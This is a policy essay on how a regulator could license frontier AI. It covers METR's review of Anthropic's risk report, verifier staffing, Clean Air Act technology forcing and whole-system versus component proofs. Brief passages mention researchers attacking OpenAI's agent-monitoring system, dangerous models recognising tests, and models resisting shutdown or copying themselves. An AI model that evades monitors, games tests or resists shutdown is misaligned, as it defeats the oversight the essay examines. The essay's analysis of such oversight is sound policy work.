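Private access also changed what METR could say about Anthropic's own claims. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public sentence was not false, but it implied a wider margin below two than there was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic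 risks from the mid-July models were low, but also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A good assessor can find weak reasoning as well as missing facts, and can raise objections that no proof checker could. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case was a survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions badly.

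A risk report can avoid heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redacted no information important to its conclusions except where METR noted it. Questions about how fast a company's research is moving are probably harder to answer in public than questions about whether its agents might misbehave.

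The obvious arrangement for a permit is for the regulator to see all the evidence and the public to see a redacted version. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, recommends that companies file a confidential unredacted copy and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions. At present, the US government would have to demand such material case by case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and repeats a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company to learn the rest.

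Whoever holds these secrets becomes a target. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A regulator with the private files of every leading developer would attract much more determined attackers.

### Staff and deadlines

The US government's AI testing centre, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), develops evaluation methods and tests models by agreement with their developers, but has no regulatory authority of its own. In June OpenAI proposed making CAISI's evaluations compulsory before release. Khan points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity, because if it were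 slow or understaffed, models could be released before it had finished evaluating them.

METR's work gives a rough idea of the staff required. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to assess one question at one company. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each needed two assessments a year on four such questions, the work would take about 1,100 person-weeks a year, or around 25 full-time staff. An early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for the centre, which would easily pay for them.

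A regulator would have more trouble finding people who can check the evidence than paying them. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and AI companies can offer more than either METR or the regulator. Khan adds that a government evaluator would need access to models and methods it currently lacks. Security clearances and rules about sharing classified information would slow it down further.

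Time is the tighter limit, because the voluntary federal review lasts 30 days and METR needed eleven weeks. METR would have needed six or seven people to do the same work in 30 days, assuming they could divide it neatly and Anthropic answered every question immediately. Some useful checks are much quicker. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

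If a developer may release its model whenever the regulator misses a deadline, the developer has a reason to be slow. It could hand over its logs in the last week, in a format that nobody else uses, and then release the model on time. A better rule would pause the deadline while the regulator waits for the developer to answer. The developer would then gain nothing by delaying, and the regulator could not blame the developer for its own delays.

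### Is there anyone to hire?

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the detailed judgement to licensed private verifiers, who would assess each of the largest developers every six months. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects this to create a market that attracts former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and people from government safety institutes. He thinks competition will keep the quality of verifiers high, because no developer wants one that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But some developers also won't want a verifier with a reputation for finding problems. King relies on the Commerce Department to take licences away from biased or careless verifiers, which will work only if the department can identify them.

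ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says an independent private market for assurance "does not yet exist" and will take time to develop, so the government must do the checking at first. It could then gradually hand the work to approved private firms while keeping the power to step in. Khan similarly argues that, with only about five companies to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, concludes that California, too, will need to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

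METR and a few other groups can clearly do serious assessments. But METR does not take payment for them, and the companies decide whether to give it access. This is far from a supply of verifiers that a law could require every large developer to use. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme, legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the US. Building these would take years at the normal speed, and Khan warns Congress against overriding state laws before the federal replacement can work.

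### What each kind of evidence asks of the regulator

| Evidence | What a computer or technician can check | What needs expert judgement | What the regulator must be able to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | Whether a random sample of the tests gives the same results again | Whether the tests resemble real use, and whether the model recognised them | The tested version of the model, and the records of every run |
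| Risk estimate | The arithmetic | The data, the assumptions, and any dangers the estimate leaves out | Internal data and staff, often including trade secrets |
| Proof | Every step | Whether the specification means what the law means, and whether the assumptions are true | The code, the proof, and some way to identify the running system |

Proofs require the least work per product from a regulator, provided that many products share a specification. Experts might spend weeks debating the right formal definition of a spending cap, but the regulator could then check each new shopping agent's proof in minutes and send someone to test the clock. If every company wrote its own specification, the experts would have to repeat their work for each one, and proofs would lose much of their advantage over test reports.

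Test reports take more work to check because the regulator has to run the model, but a competent technician can do most of it. Checking them also scales well, since a random sample is enough to catch widespread cheating.

Risk estimates take the most skill to check, and more checking may not settle them. After eleven weeks with unusually good access, METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. If a permit had depended on the figure being below two, neither METR nor Anthropic could have shown whether it was. The law would have to specify whom the doubt counted against. If it counted against the developer, companies would have good reason to let assessors see more.

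## Would a demand for proof spur safer AI or act as a ban?

No developer could get a frontier model through RT3 today without narrowing what it had to prove. The Future of Life Institute, which designed the tier, expects its standards to "drive companies to innovate to meet requirements", partly by using AI to build tools that people can verify. A company would have a strong reason to look for a proof if it couldn't sell its best model without one.

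But a requirement that nobody can meet acts as a moratorium. The Cato Institute (2026) raised a related problem in July, complaining that under the White House's informal vetting of AI models, "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". A proof requirement would tell developers what standard to meet, because the law would list the properties to prove, but it wouldn't help a developer that had no way of proving them.

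Some advocates would accept that result. The institute argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the kind of system in RT3, isn't inevitable. It says there are "many powerful, profitable technologies that we have successfully banned", such as human cloning, and that safety standards alone would be enough to change course. It thinks narrower tools could provide almost all of AI's benefits, so it wants the standards to speed up work on those tools and hold back AGI until somebody can prove it controllable.

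Other politicians would prefer an explicit ban. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for "a pause on advanced AI development" and a ban on superintelligence, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. A bill from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Many RT3 systems would fit that definition, so the bill would forbid systems that the institute would allow if they came with a proof. That difference matters only if somebody can eventually produce such a proof.

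### The Clean Air Act of 1970

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) uses "technology forcing" to mean setting a standard that existing technology can't meet. A famous example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. Ford told Congress that, with the technology it knew of, it would have to stop making cars. Senator Cooper, who helped write the bill, argued in the Congressional Record that without fixed standards "you won't get the maximum effort".

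He had reason to think so. By the late 1950s, the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a crude catalytic converter, which turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, by the law professor Ann Carlson, describes how carmakers did not pursue it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls.

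The act let William Ruckelshaus, the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), postpone the 1975 limits by one year, and five companies asked him to do so. He had results from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had completed the 50,000 miles for which a car had to comply. He refused anyway, because he predicted from the tests that the companies would meet the limits in time.

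Four of the companies appealed. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit allowed him to rely on predictions if they rested on known parts of existing converters and on a reliable method, but the judges wanted better support for this prediction. They thought wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one, because an extra year would add little pollution and about one in seven American jobs depended on making cars.

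Ruckelshaus then granted the one-year delay but set interim limits, reproduced in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). The limits for California, which bought about a tenth of America's new cars, were strict enough to require converters, so carmakers could learn to mass-produce converters before having to fit them everywhere. Congress postponed the full limits in 1974 and 1977, according to the EPA's timeline, *Milestones*.

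| Grams per mile | Cars without controls | Original limit | Interim limit for 1975 | Limit after the 1977 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 by 1975 | 1.5 (0.9 in California) | 0.41 by 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 by 1975 | 15 (9 in California) | 3.4 by 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 by 1976 | 3.1 (2.0 in California) | 1.0 by 1981 |

New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, years late and after Congress had made the nitrogen oxide limit two and a half times as loose. But the law clearly worked. Carlson says cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970. Lead ruins a converter's catalyst, so the rules also brought in unleaded gasoline, and lead in the air fell sharply. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, cite an EPA estimate that the 90% cuts added $746 to the cost of each car. They also found that companies took out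 more patents on emission controls in the 1970s and 1990s, when the government was tightening limits, than in the 1980s, though patents on other car technology followed a similar pattern.

### What the airbag rule adds

The same companies faced another technology-forcing rule at the same time, and it failed. In 1970 the federal road safety agency required devices that would protect people in the front seats automatically by July 1973, by which it meant airbags. The rule set a measurable limit on injuries to a dummy in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, and General Motors had already built working airbags. But the company sold only 10,000 between 1974 and 1976 and then stopped selling them. Airbags didn't become standard in any big American carmaker's domestic range until Chrysler fitted them in 1988, mostly because customers had become willing to pay for safety.

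Gerard and Lave attribute the difference largely to how the agencies enforced their rules. The EPA could grant only one year's delay, and carmakers had to persuade Congress for any further delay. The safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, so it was easier to lobby. Lee and colleagues think this explanation neglects how hard each technology was to develop. That seems fair, but a measurable target and a working prototype were evidently not enough by themselves.

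### Would the same pressure produce proofs?

Congress could limit carbon monoxide emissions to 3.4 grams per mile before anyone knew how to meet the limit, because the quantity was already well defined. A proof checker can establish compliance more clearly than any exhaust test, but only if the requirement is stated formally, and there is no agreed formal statement of "controllable" or "robust to malicious use".

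Proofs about a whole frontier model also lack an established scientific basis like the chemistry behind catalytic converters. In 1972 the EPA could point to a car that had met the limits and to several kinds of converter that nearly had. The D.C. Circuit distinguished between "prediction and prophecy", and by that test a regulator could reasonably predict that companies will soon formally verify small kernels, payment programs and shutdown circuits, because people have already verified similar systems. A deadline for proving that a frontier model never resists being turned off would be closer to prophecy, since such resistance still lacks a formal definition and better AI provers won't supply one.

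Relaxing the rule honestly would also be harder. When Ruckelshaus raised the carbon monoxide limit from 3.4 to 15 grams, anyone could see what the public had lost. If a regulator accepted a narrower definition of controllability, the certificate would look the same, and few people could tell how much safety had been lost.

The regulator would probably come under pressure to do this. The EPA had the legal power to stop the sale of every car that missed the limits, but the court thought it would "undoubtedly never" use that power. If no proofs existed by the deadline, an AI regulator would have to either take products away from businesses that depended on them or soften the requirement. The institute's tiers leave the details of the specification to national authorities, who might be able to soften it without a vote.

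The judges also noticed that relaxing a standard late hurts the company that tried hardest to meet it. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors on converters, but cars with stricter controls drove worse. If the EPA had relaxed the limits at the last minute to rescue General Motors, Ford would have been left with the less attractive cars. Similarly, an AI company that expected the proof requirement to be dropped would be foolish to restrict its model to make proof possible. Companies would be more likely to believe a deadline that only the legislature could move, with one limited exception written in from the start.

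The EPA could at least use hearings to find out what was possible. The carmakers' settlement with the Justice Department barred them from sharing research on emissions, and Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the hearings helped fill that gap. An AI regulator could hold similar hearings before choosing what developers must prove. Otherwise, it would have to rely on developers who benefit from understating what is possible, or on advocates and software vendors who benefit from overstating it.

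### Who would bear the cost?

A proof costs roughly the same however many customers a product has. If it costs $500,000, a company with a million customers pays 50 cents for each, and one with 5,000 customers pays $100. In 2026 AEI, a free-market think tank, objected to government approval on these grounds, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb compliance costs that would keep startups out. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, had already quoted a group that feared licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around the big companies.

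Rules can exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, but sharing proofs would help them more. A startup could run its agent on seL4, a free and formally verified kernel, and use a payment program that somebody else had already proved correct. Developers can reuse proofs about components in this way, but they could not reuse a proof about a rival's whole model.

Developers that publish their models' weights would have the most trouble, because they can't make strangers keep the safeguards that a proof relies on. In practice, a strict RT3 would forbid open release. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies published a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly (Miller 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). They warned that premature limits could "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas"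 (quoted in Su 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper). Many of these companies make money when other people run open models, though their warning could still be right.

Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate from July that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If America alone blocked the release of a dangerous hacking model, a downloadable one with similar skills might appear within a year. That delay could still be useful for fixing vulnerable software, but a whole-system proof would probably take much longer.

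Requiring permission to deploy AI also raises a constitutional problem, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends designing any licence for them as though they might.

Users would lose the benefits of any system that was refused. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, opposed the Sanders and Casar bill, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. Marchand, in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, worries that cautious officials would refuse medical AI that could save patients' lives. Approval systems do have this bias, because the public can usually identify the people a bad product harmed but not those a missing product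 would have saved. The institute answers that narrow tools can provide nearly all the same benefits. That may be right about cancer scans, but it is harder to believe about research assistants, which are useful largely because they are general.

The Free State Foundation (2026) argued in April that licensing would leave American products behind those of countries without it. The institute replies that uncontrollable AGI threatens the country that builds it more than anyone else, so a lead in building it would be worthless. That reply is reasonable if the danger is that the system escapes control, but it does not address a rival that keeps control of a powerful hacking system and uses it against other countries.

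The car rules are somewhat reassuring here, because Volvo and Honda also had to meet them to sell in America. A foreign company would likewise need the AI permit to serve American customers. But the permit wouldn't bind a foreign army, or do much about an AI model that anyone can download.

### The objections to licensing in 2026

For much of 2026, critics of licensing argued about a review system that was officially voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the president's June order on voluntary reviews had created a licensing system in practice, and pointed out that the government had since restricted GPT-5.6 as well as Fable. The Center for American Progress, which usually takes the opposite side on regulation, also called the arrangement "voluntary" in name only.

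Just Security gave the best reply from supporters of licensing. It noted that the order also created a government benchmark for when a model's hacking skills become dangerous, which a proper licensing system would need. It argued that the order's weakness was that the review wasn't binding. A published threshold would partly answer Cato's complaint.

AEI also argued that certification gives "a false sense of security", because a government can hardly certify models as safe if developers can't eliminate their own models' errors. This is a good argument against certifying a model as simply "safe", but a much weaker one against certifying a specific limit, such as that the payment program can't pay out more than $200 a day.

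The word "proven" also caused some confusion. After reports that the White House might require approval, its economic adviser Kevin Hassett said models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted by Encode. Drug companies prove safety with trials on patients, and approved drugs still have side effects, so his comparison supports statistical evidence and monitoring rather than formal proof.

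State legislatures have been moving away from even modest versions of RT3's demands. CSIS notes that California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept that requirement. A shutdown switch is one of the few RT3 requirements that engineers could largely prove they had met today.

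### Proving the whole system or only parts of it

A permit rule can refuse a safe system or allow a dangerous one. Suppose developers apply for permits for 100 AI systems, of which 90 are safe enough and 10 are dangerous. Suppose also that nobody can yet prove that a whole system is safe.

One rule demands that proof anyway and refuses everybody. Under a second rule, the regulator starts with the same demand but gives in and accepts a weak specification that half the applicants can prove they meet. If meeting it is unrelated to whether a system is dangerous, half of the safe systems and half of the dangerous ones get through. A third rule requires proof only for particular parts and properties, such as the payment program and the shutdown switch, and uses tests and monitoring for everything else. Suppose it wrongly refuses a tenth of the safe systems and approves a fifth of the dangerous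 ones.

| Rule | Safe systems refused | Dangerous systems allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-system proof, strictly enforced | 90 | 0 |
| Whole-system proof, weak specification | 45 | 5 |
| Proof of components, tests for the rest | 9 | 2 |

With these invented numbers, the component rule allows more safe systems and fewer dangerous ones than the weakened rule. Compared with the strict rule, it allows 81 more safe systems and two more dangerous ones. The strict rule is therefore better only if a dangerous system does more harm than about 40 safe ones do good. That is almost certainly not true of shopping agents, but it could easily be true of systems capable of helping somebody start a pandemic.

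The component rule's error rate is the least certain number in the table. If dangerous models can recognise tests, or share a weakness that the tests don't cover, the rule might allow all ten. The strict rule's zero is also optimistic, because it excludes any dangerous model that people can download from abroad.

How strict a regulator should be also depends on which mistakes it can undo. An EPA official argued in 1972 for holding carmakers to the strict limits because the agency could relax them later if they proved impossible. "You can correct the one; you probably can't correct the other", he said of the two possible mistakes. His argument fits AI better than it fitted cars. A regulator can approve next year a system that it refused this year, although that may be too late for patients who needed it in the meantime, but it can't recall published weights. This is a reason to be strict about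 open release of the most dangerous models, and about systems that might copy themselves elsewhere, even where a supervised trial of the same model would be reasonable.

The component rule is also the one that could push companies to develop new technology, as the Clean Air Act did, because it would give them an achievable target. A regulator might start with agents that move money, require proof within two years that they can't exceed a spending cap, and extend the requirement to other agents once the tools were cheap, much as carmakers introduced catalytic converters in California first. It could require proof of more properties as researchers learned to define them.
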